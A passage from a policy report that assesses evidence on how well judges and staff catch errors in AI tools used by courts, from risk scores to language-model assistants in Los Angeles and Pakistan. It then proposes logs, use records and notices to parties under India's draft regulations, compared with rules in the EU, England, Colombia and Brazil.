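Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override the scores and show little sign of using them as a shortcut. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the falling use of scores in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. The evidence beyond Virginia and Dane County is weaker. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

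The review is good evidence that judges don't simply follow risk scores, but much weaker evidence that they would catch errors in an AI research memo. One reason for the difference is that the scores aren't very accurate. Researchers often measure a risk tool by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above one who doesn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In the studies the review covers, pretrial tools got between 0.64 and 0.73. A judge with 15 years of bail hearings has some reason to discount a forecast of that quality, but may have less reason to doubt a fluent paragraph with a citation, and may have no memory of the cited case to compare it with.

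Judges also vary widely around the average. According to the review, Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges considered aggravating circumstances in the case reports, information the algorithm didn't have. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct.

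Laboratory results are mixed. In one experiment in the review, people changed their forecasts in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But the review also lists several experiments in which judges anchored on a number they had seen. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* used two experiments with simulated court cases to test something closer to an AI recommendation. Participants read testimony and judged the case either before or after seeing an AI assessment. When the AI was wrong, participants who judged the case first gave verdicts closer to what the testimony indicated than those who saw the AI assessment first.

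The courtroom and laboratory findings are probably compatible. Virginia's judges had their own information about each defendant, years of experience with the tool and a settled view about young offenders, while the laboratory participants had some testimony and a recommendation. An Indian trial judge who reads an AI summary before opening a 600-page file is at that moment more like the participants.

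### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The most useful study of language models on this question concerns default judgments, which a court grants when the defendant doesn't respond. There is no opponent to point out mistakes, so the court's own review is often the only check. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes checking each request for default judgment against over a dozen statutory requirements.

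In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy unpaid debts. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing the requirements checked in the audit, although six had defects serious enough for rejection. The court reviewed these requests without AI, so the results are a useful baseline for assessing an AI tool in a busy court.

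The researchers then built a tool that checks each requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and links the recommendation to quotations or tables in the case file. The software finds each quotation in the original document before the language model writes its explanation, so the model can't invent one. In a controlled study, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the tool, for up to ten minutes per case.

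With the tool, students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent about 26% less time on each requirement. The gains were largest when they had to search through many pages. For example, they made 62% fewer errors when checking the debt's balance at the time the original lender wrote it off.

Averaged across the seven requirements, students working alone were right about 88% of the time, the tool alone about 93%, and students with the tool about 94%. The tool by itself could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement over unaided students. Human review may have added the remaining point, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

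That gain is surprisingly small. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes, which should have cut the error rate from about 7% to below 4%, but it fell only to about 6%. The students must therefore have introduced new errors, mostly by rejecting correct recommendations. Running out of time may also have caused some errors, because the study's website marked unfinished items as satisfied.

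Worledge and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often students with the tool accepted a wrong recommendation in a case that students without it had reviewed correctly. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, but it occurred across requirements. When checking debtors' addresses, students with the tool found 12 of the 19 defects, and students without it found 13. When students checked whether the company had asked for more money than its original complaint sought, the tool raised the number of defects found from 11 to 17 of 18. The numbers are small, so one or two cases could change the results.

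Court attorneys have more experience than the students but less than half as much time, and nobody has tested the tool with them. The task also suits human review unusually well, because each recommendation concerns a specific fact and reviewers can open the evidence with one click. Reviewers would probably do worse with a draft order refusing bail, where the mistake could be leaving out a consideration.

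### A trial with sitting judges in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which randomly assigned 1,559 working trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group, with 1,197 judges, got JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes before answering, along with training in how to use it and verify its answers. Another 180 judges got the chatbot but only a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

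The specific training greatly increased use of the chatbot. Judges who received it submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had the chatbot and the general course. They also made more requests to improve or summarise text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which are harder to verify. Districts with a median share of these trained judges resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% more than average. Appeals per resolved case fell very slightly.

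This is the best evidence so far that a language model can help an overloaded trial court, and Pakistan's courts resemble India's more closely than Wisconsin's do. But the researchers didn't measure how often judges caught the chatbot's mistakes. Appeal rates are a poor substitute, because a litigant who doesn't know that a judge relied on an invented fact may have no reason to appeal. Reversals would be more informative, but they take years to appear in the records. Writing quality improved slightly, but a well-written judgment can still rest on a wrong precedent. The quality ratings came from a language model that compared judgments written before and after the training. Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

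In the chat logs, about a fifth of prompts asked JudgeGPT to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much input from the judge. Errors would probably matter most in the answers to these prompts, but Mehmood and colleagues can't show how carefully judges reviewed them.

### How many errors get through

If an AI tool produces 200 outputs and 5% are wrong, there are ten errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them finds six and misses four. In general, the number of errors left after review is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of outputs, *e* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches.

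The table repeats the example with different values. Its last column gives the share of correct outputs that the reviewer can wrongly change before the review adds as many errors as it removes.

| Outputs | Wrong | Errors caught | Errors before review | Errors remaining | Break-even rate of wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 60% | 10 | 4 | 3.2% |
| 200 | 10% | 60% | 20 | 8 | 6.7% |
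| 200 | 1% | 60% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| 400 | 5% | 60% | 20 | 8 | 3.2% |
| 400 | 5% | 40% | 20 | 12 | 2.1% |
| 400 | 1% | 40% | 4 | 2.4 | 0.4% |

If a reviewer stays equally careful, doubling the workload doubles the remaining errors, but staying equally careful seems unlikely. Someone with 20 hours a month has six minutes for each of 200 outputs and three minutes for each of 400. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, the remaining errors triple from four to 12. The size of that fall is a guess, since none of these studies varied the reviewers' workload. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan school, similarly notes that people who review decisions by Google's spam protection have many cases and tight schedules.

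A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who checks 200 outputs a month should expect about two errors, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

The last column is less intuitive. A reviewer does more good than harm only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. In the original example, wrongly changing six of the 190 correct outputs would cancel out the six corrections. When only 1% of outputs are wrong, wrongly changing two of the 198 correct outputs would more than cancel out the benefit. The Los Angeles results suggest that this is a practical concern. As tools improve, courts should probably shift some of their concern from reviewers who accept too much to reviewers who change outputs without checking the source.

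Like the word error rate, this calculation gives every error the same weight. A court could reasonably accept a reviewer who makes a few harmless changes while catching one serious mistake.

Adding a second reviewer, as Judge Wingate did in Mississippi, could help. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of errors, the first would reduce ten errors to four, and the second would reduce those to an average of 1.6. The improvement would usually be smaller, because errors the first reviewer misses tend to be harder to catch. It would be smaller still if each reviewer checked less carefully because the other was also checking.

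### Whether oversight rules make bad tools acceptable

The most influential critique of human oversight, Green (2021), predates nearly all court use of language models. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. As a result, the policies make faulty tools look legitimate without fixing them, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by blaming the person who approved the output.

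Parts of the Indian draft fit this description. Regulation 8(1) makes the officer solely accountable for a decision made with AI, even if a committee chose a poor tool and gave the officer three minutes to check each output. The supplier's contract must require it to indemnify the court for harm caused by defects, but the judges and officials who approve a tool face no comparable consequence. The impact assessment has to explain how human review will work, but the draft doesn't require anyone to show that the review works.

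Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human review works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

There are some good arguments for human review. The Los Angeles study indicates that people can catch most of a tool's mistakes when the evidence is easy to check, so Green's first claim now looks too broad. In Dane County, the judge's decisions were better than the algorithm's, so giving a human the final say prevented some unnecessary bail. Someone also has to be accountable for a judgment. A litigant needs a judge's decision to appeal, which a committee's procurement records can't replace, and an appeal court needs to know which judge adopted the reasoning.

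Another reply is that the existing system also makes errors. During a long public approval process for the Los Angeles tool, debtors would still depend on a four-minute review that, in the audit sample, rejected none of six seriously defective requests. Delay therefore also harms people, though they are less visible than those harmed by a new tool.

None of this really answers Green's demand for evidence before adoption. Worledge and colleagues ran their study with 66 students in four-hour sessions, which is small enough for a High Court to repeat with its own staff. Requiring democratic approval of every tool seems excessive for a program that assigns courtrooms, and it may conflict with judicial independence if legislators give the approval. But a court that relies on human review as its main safeguard should have to test the reviewers as well as the software.

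### When the model follows the law more closely than the judge

Two experiments cast some doubt on the usual assumption that a human reviewer is more reliable than the AI. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in earlier research. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the conviction. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, much as law students had done.

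War crimes appeals are unusual, so the follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used an ordinary car accident. The court had found $750,000 in damages for pain and similar losses, and the judge had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska, which doesn't. Half of the cases were set in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The other half were set in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. In this experiment, that was the state where both people lived. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones without step-by-step reasoning,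 and they did only slightly worse.

If one of these judges had the final say over GPT-5 and replaced its answers with their own, they would turn about 48 of every 100 correct answers into wrong ones, by the experiment's definition of correct.

But the experiment doesn't show that real overrides would be this bad, mainly because the judges never saw GPT-5's answer. A judge who reads a correct analysis with the relevant authority attached may well accept it. GPT-5 also had unusually good materials, including a previous judge's findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the full text of every cited authority. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, by contrast, the authorities were fake, so a person who checks the materials is still valuable even if the model reasons from them perfectly.

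What counts as an error is also disputed. South Dakota's test leaves the judge some discretion, so departing from the experiment's answer there may be legitimate. Legal realists argue that judges depart from strict rules for moral and practical reasons, and that the law develops partly because they do. Posner and Saran take this view seriously and suggest that, if it is right, a perfectly formalistic machine could endanger the rule of law. The realist argument is strongest for open-ended standards and much weaker as a justification for ignoring Wyoming's simple rule about where the accident happened.

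The value of an override therefore depends on the judge's reason for it. A judge may have information the model lacked, such as the aggravating facts that the better judges in Angelova's study noticed. A judge may instead be applying a value that the legal system accepts, as Virginia's judges did with young offenders, or may override the model only because they like one of the parties. All three count equally toward the override rate, so a court would need written reasons to tell them apart.

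Regulation 40 doesn't require officers to give any reasons. If it required reasons only for overrides, a tired officer could avoid the extra work by accepting every output. A better rule would ask for a sentence of explanation for each rejected output and for a random sample of accepted ones.

### Which review designs have evidence behind them

The two experiments with simulated cases directly support deciding before seeing the AI output. Deciding first also appears to sacrifice little of the benefit of correct AI output. In the first experiment, people who saw a correct AI assessment before judging seemed to do better, but the advantage was not statistically significant in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample. For a bail order, the judge could write down the result and the main reason in a few lines before opening an AI draft. This would make the "independent judicial evaluation"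 in regulation 20 much more meaningful. Deciding first wouldn't help with transcripts, because the officer has no view about what a witness said until they read the text or hear the recording.

Linking AI output to its source material also has good support. The students in Los Angeles could open the exact page behind each recommendation, and Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of evidence reduced over-reliance. They also cite experiments in which free-form explanations of a model's answer made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. This is a problem for the Indian draft, because such an explanation could satisfy its test of explainability. A page reference would be more useful than an explanation that may make the officer more confident without making the output easier to check.

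In an experiment with 206 law students that Worledge and colleagues describe, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This is only one study of one type of document, but it is a reason for courts to try highlighting before they buy a summarising tool, especially since highlighting leaves the original text in front of the reader.

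The evidence for checklists is more suggestive. Even without AI, the students in Los Angeles rejected more defective cases than the court had. They worked through an explicit list of requirements, which the court's standard procedure didn't include, but they also had more time, so it isn't clear how much the list contributed. There is strong evidence that Pakistan's targeted training course moved judges towards requests whose answers are easier to verify, but no evidence on whether it made them better at spotting a false answer.

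None of these studies tested the effect of a signature alone, which is roughly the Indian draft's requirement that an officer certify a transcript. A High Court could measure fairly cheaply how often certifying officers catch errors by planting known errors in copies of real transcripts and mixing them into the officers' normal work. It would keep the correct versions so that no planted error reached a case file. With 20 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the court would need several months of results before judging an individual officer. It could tell much sooner if officers were missing nearly every error.

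## What goes in the case file and what parties are told

Planting errors in AI transcripts can show how carefully officers check them on average, but a party who wants to know what happened in a particular case needs a record made at the time.

Courts can keep three different records of AI use, and the rules often don't distinguish between them. A log is a list of events that software stores automatically, such as who used it, when, and what it produced. A use record is an entry for a particular case that shows which tool someone used, for what, and who checked the result. A notice tells the parties about the use. A court can easily have one without the others. For instance, a translation tool may log every document on a supplier's server, while the case file doesn't mention the tool and the witness never learns that software translated her words.

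A reasonable arrangement would look like this:

| Record | Who writes it | Who can read it | How long the court keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The software | Technical staff and auditors, but a judge's prompts only for a specific reason | Until the time for appeals has passed |
| Use record | Whoever ran the tool and whoever checked the output | The parties and any appeal court | As long as the case file |
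| Notice | The judge or the registry | The parties, in a language they understand | As long as the case file |

The Draft Regulations from the Supreme Court of India don't expressly require AI tools to keep logs, and they set no retention period for logs, declarations or notices. Regulation 9 does require courts to have ways to detect and document errors, which would be hard without logs. But the draft's data minimisation principle lets a tool keep only the personal data it strictly needs for its purpose. A cautious administrator could conclude that a translation tool must delete a witness's statement as soon as the translation is finished. Deleting it would protect the witness's privacy but destroy the evidence of what the tool did. Courts can avoid this conflict by saving the input and output in the case file, where the usual confidentiality rules apply, and then deleting both from the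 tool.

The EU AI Act has more detailed rules on logs. Under Article 12, a high-risk tool must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. The provider (Article 19) and the court that deploys the tool (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the tool's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

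Six months is too short for many appeals. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the tribunal that cited six fake authorities made its order in August 2024. If it had deleted its logs after six months, they would have been gone by the end of February 2025, before the appeal tribunal ruled in September 2025 and the Supreme Court examined the authorities in 2026. A European court could reasonably decide that the purpose of a legal research tool calls for a longer period, but the Act doesn't specify one.

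The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results. A legal research tool's log apparently doesn't have to identify who checked its output.

Logs are less useful to a litigant than use records, but they are harder to embellish. If a log shows that an officer opened a 40-page transcript at 10:42 and certified it at 10:44, the officer can't have listened to the recording, even if the use record describes a full check. The people who write use records are reporting on their own care, so auditors should compare a sample of the records with the logs.

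### A model use record

Suppose a landlord is trying to evict a tenant, and a neighbour has given a written statement in Malayalam. The case reaches an appeal judge who works in English, and a court officer runs the statement through a translation tool. The use record could look like this (all the details are fictional):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | The court's approved translation tool, version 4.1 |
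| Date | 14 September 2026, 10:42 |
| Task | Translate a witness statement from Malayalam into English for the appeal judge |
| Input | Document 23, the signed statement (six pages), with no added instructions |
| Output kept | Document 23A, the unedited translation, and document 23B, the corrected version |
| Checker | A named court translator, who compared all six pages with the original |
| Corrections | Page 2: "I did not see the notice" replaces "I saw the notice". Page 5: "3 April" replaces "4 March" |

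The version matters because suppliers update their models. If version 4.1 is later found to drop negatives often, the court can search for every statement processed with it. Without a record of the version, the court would have to either recheck every statement or leave them all unchecked.

The court has to save the unedited output because it may not be able to produce it again. Language models often choose partly at random among the likely next words, so the same statement can be translated differently a second time, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the software by then. Keeping the unedited translation alongside the corrected one also lets a party check that the officer corrected the software's mistakes without adding new ones.

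The checker's entry describes what the translator did, because "verified" could mean anything from a full comparison to a quick look for odd English. If an officer skips verification under the exception in regulation 8(3), the written reasons belong in the same place, where the parties can read them. The draft requires the reasons but doesn't specify where to record them.

The software can fill in most of these fields. The translator would have to write only the last two, and a computer could list the differences if both versions were saved. The extra work should then take a minute or two, much less than checking six pages of translation.

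### Kerala's audit and India's missing form

Kerala's policy for its district courts already requires part of this. Courts must keep "a detailed audit of all instances" of AI use, including the tools used and the human verification process, according to Bar and Bench's list of the guidelines. The policy is mandatory and violations can lead to disciplinary action, according to *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, an entry in an online database from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes.

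Logging all instances of AI use is demanding now that Kerala's trial courts must use software to record depositions. A court that takes five depositions a day on 250 days a year would need 1,250 entries for transcription alone. If clerks have to write each entry themselves, many will probably paste in the same sentence each time. But asking for the verification process is a good idea, because it should make the clerk specify whether they listened to the recording or read the text.

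The listed guidelines don't require courts to record the version, the input, the output or the corrections. They also don't specify who may read the audit or how long the court must keep it, so a Kerala litigant could have a good record in their case but no clear right to see it. Staff who notice an error must report it to the Principal District Court, which passes it to the High Court's IT department. The department could use the audit records to find other affected cases, but this would be much easier if the entries included the version and the date. Chambers and Partners describes Kerala as requiring a human countersignature on all AI outputs, but the guidelines that Bar and Bench lists include no such rule.

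Regulation 43(3) of the Indian draft requires a declaration of "any Court-initiated AI use in any Court process", in the format in Annexure II. The Allahabad High Court has posted the draft with the Supreme Court's notices, but that copy ends at regulation 57, with no annexures and none listed in its table of contents. Unless the AI Committee released the form separately, the people it invited to comment couldn't tell whether the declaration would be a single tick box or something close to the model record above.

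Regulation 43(3) also doesn't specify who signs the declaration, who receives it or whether it goes into the case file. This may be the most important gap in the draft's rules on disclosure. If the declaration goes into the file, the parties can normally inspect it and an appeal court will receive it with the other papers. If the registry keeps declarations in a separate folder for the AI Secretariat, they will mainly serve the administrators.

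Taken literally, the duty is also very broad. "Court process" includes scheduling, filing and record management, so a court would have to declare its use of a program that fills in the date on a summons. Chambers and Partners similarly argues that regulation 43 as a whole could cover routine and low-risk uses. A final version could let a court make one standing declaration for each administrative tool and require individual declarations only for outputs that enter the record of a case or reach the judge.

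### When a tool "materially assists" the court

Separately from any declaration of use, regulation 43(1) requires a court to inform the parties in a "timely and accessible manner" when an AI tool "materially assists" in case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that may affect the conduct of their proceedings. That list omits transcription, translation, legal research and drafting. Regulation 43(2) fills most of the gap by extending the duty to all the permitted uses specified in regulation 19, which include transcription, translation and research.

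Regulation 43(2) does not make clear whether the court must still consider materiality or whether every listed use requires a notice. The first reading seems better, because the clause extends "the obligation under sub-regulation (1)", and materiality is part of that obligation. But the words "in all permitted uses" support the second reading, and a cautious registry might follow it.

Drafting is a worse problem because it isn't among the uses listed in regulation 19. A party might therefore receive notice that software helped schedule the hearing but not that software wrote the first draft of the order. The declaration under regulation 43(3) would cover drafting, but that helps the party only if they can see it.

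The ban on "undisclosed" AI systems in regulation 20(1)(e) may offer a way around this. "Undisclosed" could mean that the court never made the tool public, for example in its AI register, or that it didn't tell the parties. The second meaning fits the purpose of the clause better, because a public list of tools doesn't help a tenant who doesn't know that the court used one on her neighbour's statement. It would also give the parties firmer protection, because a Chief Justice could relax regulation 43 but not regulation 20.

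Regulation 43 leaves the decision on materiality to "the Courts", so in practice the judge or officer who used the tool will probably make it, though they are badly placed to do so. A judge who read an AI summary before opening the file may sincerely believe that the summary made no difference, and the experiments with simulated cases suggest that such a belief can be wrong. The judge also has some interest in finding the AI use immaterial, because a notice invites questions.

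A better test would be based on what an error in the output could do, rather than how much the tool helped. The court would inform the parties if an error could change the result, delay a hearing for someone in custody or alter the record that an appeal court sees. An AI translation of a witness statement would always meet this test, while a tool that corrects spelling in a hearing notice would almost never meet it. A list of cases for hearing would meet it for a bail applicant but usually not for two companies waiting for a commercial appeal. Officers would still disagree about some uses, but they could discuss them without examining the judge's state of mind.

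The EU AI Act avoids the problem in a different way. Under Article 26(11), the deployer of a high-risk tool listed in Annex III must inform people when the tool makes or helps make decisions about them. Since the high-risk class depends mostly on a tool's intended purpose, a judge doesn't have to assess how much the tool influenced a particular decision. The duty covers only natural persons, so the company in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* would not have been entitled to notice, even though the fake authorities helped push it into insolvency proceedings.

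The word "timely" also needs a definition. Parties who learn of an AI transcript the day after the witness testifies can check it while everyone still remembers the evidence, but if they first learn of it from the judgment, they can only raise it on appeal. The final text should require notice before the judge relies on the output, except perhaps in urgent matters such as a temporary order to stop a demolition.

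Regulation 43(3) separately requires lawyers to declare AI-assisted material when they file it, and regulation 43(4) lets the court ask which tool they used, how much it helped and how they verified the result. The draft gives the parties no right to ask the court the same questions. Other courts mostly expect an explanation only on request. Chambers and Partners describes this approach in Singapore, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* describes it at the Caribbean Court of Justice.

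### What judges disclose in other countries

Judges in England and Wales have no general duty to disclose their use of AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) states that judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. It treats generative AI as a potentially useful secondary tool, as long as judges follow the rest of the guidance. They must read the underlying documents, check AI output before relying on it and take personal responsibility for whatever appears in their name.

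If judges do all this, disclosure is much less important. A judge who has also read the pleadings will see the tenant's second defence even if the summary omits it. But the parties have to trust that the judge followed the guidance, because they have no way to check.

One tribunal judge has nevertheless chosen to disclose his use of AI. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) case, the taxpayers in eleven related appeals worth about £15 million applied for documents from HMRC, the UK tax authority. Judge Christopher McNall allowed the application in part and ended his decision with eight paragraphs on AI. He had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through the judiciary's secure platform, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research.

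McNall acknowledged that judges don't generally have to describe their preparatory work but thought it appropriate to do so here, in the first decision for which he had used AI. He considered the case suitable for AI because it was a procedural dispute that he could decide from the parties' written arguments, without a hearing or witnesses, and nobody's honesty was in question.

McNall's statement is a good model for a short judgment. It names the tool, the main task and the checker, but leaves out the version, the date and any corrections, which a full use record would include. "Principally" also leaves open whether he used AI for anything else. These omissions do little harm here because the parties wrote the arguments themselves. If a summary had left out one of HMRC's objections, HMRC could have noticed that the decision didn't deal with it. A party whose witness testified in another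 language would be in a much weaker position, because they might not be able to compare the translation with the original.

McNall also relied on *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, in which a higher tribunal held that a fair reading of a decision must make clear that judges have "brought their own independent judgment to bear". This principle offers an alternative to disclosure, because it tests the written reasons rather than how the judge produced them. It was probably a better safeguard before language models, which can write several pages that appear to weigh both sides carefully, so a fair reading is now weaker evidence that the judge weighed them.

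Colombia requires far more disclosure than England and Wales. Its rules followed a case in which a labour court judge used ChatGPT to extend the arguments of a ruling on the fundamental rights of a person with autism (Ámbito Jurídico, 2024). The Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling in decision T-323 of 2024 and called for guidelines. The Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) cites a July 2024 survey in which about 30% of responding court staff said they had used AI tools at work.

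Under Article 10 of the Colombian rules, judges and staff must disclose their use of generative AI when it ends up affecting a substantive decision. The disclosure can appear in the decision, a footnote or an annex, or elsewhere in the file, and it must include:

- the tool, the model and the company that provides it;
- the date of use, and confirmation that the user read and accepted the tool's terms;
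- the purpose, the way the person used the tool and the prompts they entered;
- the location of any AI text in the decision, set apart by quotation marks, bold, italics or similar.

This is the closest existing rule to the model use record, and its stated purpose is to let interested parties contest the AI results. But while Article 9 requires users to verify the output, Article 10 doesn't require them to record who verified it, how, or what they corrected. A party would learn that the judge had accepted the software company's terms of use, but not whether anyone had opened the cited cases.

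Marking AI text works well when a judge pastes in a whole paragraph. It is much harder when the judge has rewritten the paragraph several times but kept its structure and half its phrases. Some judges will mark the whole passage and others none of it, and both could defend their choice. Saving the original output would be more reliable, because readers could compare it with the final text.

In Brazil, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it there, under Article 19 of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Either way, the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Menna Barreto (2026) concludes in *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?* that judges are not required to disclose AI use in a decision.

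The Brazilian resolution requires courts to inform people outside the judiciary about AI in the services they receive, but mainly through general notices, guides and information material. The main screen of electronic case systems must also list the AI models in use, with the version and the date of the last update. So a litigant can find out that the court has a drafting model without learning whether it wrote any part of the judgment in their case.

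The automatic record is the best part of the Brazilian approach because it doesn't depend on judges remembering to fill in a form. But the court's system can't automatically record what happens in the private accounts that the resolution lets some judges use. Judges must report that use to their court, so the record depends on self-reporting where the court has the least control. The resolution also requires systems bought from suppliers to offer the option of deleting prompts or not storing them. This protects confidential material, but an auditor might later be able to see that a judge used the tool without being able to see what the judge used it for.

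UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts leave countries room to choose between these approaches. Chambers and Partners counts 15 principles in them, and CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes the aim as gaining efficiency without weakening human judgment, fairness or fundamental rights. These principles are so general that a judge in São Paulo and a judge in Bogotá could both claim to respect them, although only the judge in Bogotá has to tell the parties about AI use. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports that Paraguay's Supreme Court, which developed its own rules with UNESCO's support, requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes. As with "materially assists", someone has to decide whether a tool's role counts as "influence".

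### How much the parties should be told

The main argument for disclosure is that parties cannot contest an AI-assisted step they don't know about. Open Government Partnership's *Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends that justice systems disclose clearly and consistently when and how they use AI, whether for organisation or advice. Disclosure also helps a party decide what to check. A lawyer who knows that software produced the transcript will check the recording for missing words like "not", and one who knows an AI tool found the precedents will look them up.

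A notice that AI was used would help most where the parties have the least time and money for checking. Good lawyers sometimes find the errors without one. In *CorMedix*, the defence lawyers discovered the false quotations in the American judge's opinion without being told that an intern had used ChatGPT. Large companies in securities cases can afford to have someone check every quotation, but a tenant facing eviction usually can't. Even in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, which involved a bank and a corporate guarantor, an appeal tribunal missed the fake authorities.

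The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could expose a judge's private deliberations. Courts generally don't let parties read a judge's notes and early drafts or question the judge about how they reached a decision. This secrecy lets judges test ideas without having to defend them later, and it keeps appeals focused on the published reasons.

Prompts can reveal a judge's thinking even more clearly than notes. A judge who is inclined to grant bail might ask a chatbot for the strongest reasons to refuse it, to test that view. Colombia's rules would put the prompt in the case file, and if the judge then refused bail, the accused could read it as proof that the judge wanted to refuse from the start. Many judges would probably respond to such rules by asking blander questions or using a chatbot secretly, and neither would improve their decisions.

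But deliberative secrecy is a much weaker reason to hide the rest of the use record. A judge may keep notes on a witness's evidence private, but the parties are entitled to see the evidence. An AI transcript or translation is part of the material the judge decides from, and disclosing how the court produced it reveals nothing about the judge's reasoning. The same is true of a new precedent that the tool found. The parties should have a chance to address it, however the judge found it.

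It is harder to decide what to disclose about summaries and drafts. A human law clerk's summary is normally private, and clerks in many courts also write first drafts without the parties being told which sentences are theirs. Judges can fairly ask why software should be different. One reason is that AI text has unusual errors that a reader can look for, such as an invented paragraph attributed to a real case. A judge can use a sentence like McNall's to warn the parties about such errors without revealing the prompts or the draft. That seems a sensible minimum for any judgment in which AI summarised the evidence or composed the reasons. The court could keep the prompts and the unedited output under seal, and an appeal court could open them if there were a specific reason to suspect a problem.

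Regulation 20(1)(i) of the Indian draft is compatible with this arrangement. It forbids using AI in a way that may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations, but it doesn't forbid telling the parties that the court used AI. The clause may matter more for logs. The AI Secretariat that inspects the tools belongs to the same High Court that disciplines trial judges, so a trial judge might reasonably worry that a superior will read every question they have asked an AI research assistant. Routine audits should therefore use logs that omit the judge's name and prompts wherever possible, and anyone who wants to see the prompts should have to give a written reason.

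The risk of pointless challenges is another reasonable objection to disclosure, but it is a poor argument for saying nothing. If the parties later discover AI use that the judge didn't mention, that will probably damage the court's credibility more. Still, a losing party may treat any mention of AI as a ground of appeal, even if the software only made a chronology that everyone agrees is correct. Brazil's resolution seems to reflect a related concern, since it aims to inform litigants about AI use without harming the "efficiency or credibility" of proceedings and decisions.

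No court appears to have published figures on whether disclosing AI use leads to more challenges. Brazil could eventually provide some evidence, because its internal records should identify decisions written with AI help whether or not the judge mentioned it. Researchers could then compare appeal rates for AI-assisted decisions with and without disclosure. The comparison could mislead, because judges may mention AI mainly in simple cases that few people would appeal anyway.

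What the notice says also affects how many challenges it provokes. If it says only "This court may use AI tools", a suspicious litigant could worry about any part of the case but has nothing specific to check. A more useful notice in the eviction case would be: "The court used software to translate your neighbour's statement into English. A court translator compared it with the original and made two corrections. You can read both versions at the registry." A party who receives this can check six pages and either raise a specific error or find none.

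Notices lose their value if courts send too many. If a court uses software to schedule 60 two-party matters a day, notifying each party would take 120 notices a day, or 30,000 over 250 working days. Nearly all would be identical, and parties would soon learn to ignore them, including the rare one about a mistranslated witness. This is the best reason not to read regulation 43(2) as requiring notice of every listed use.

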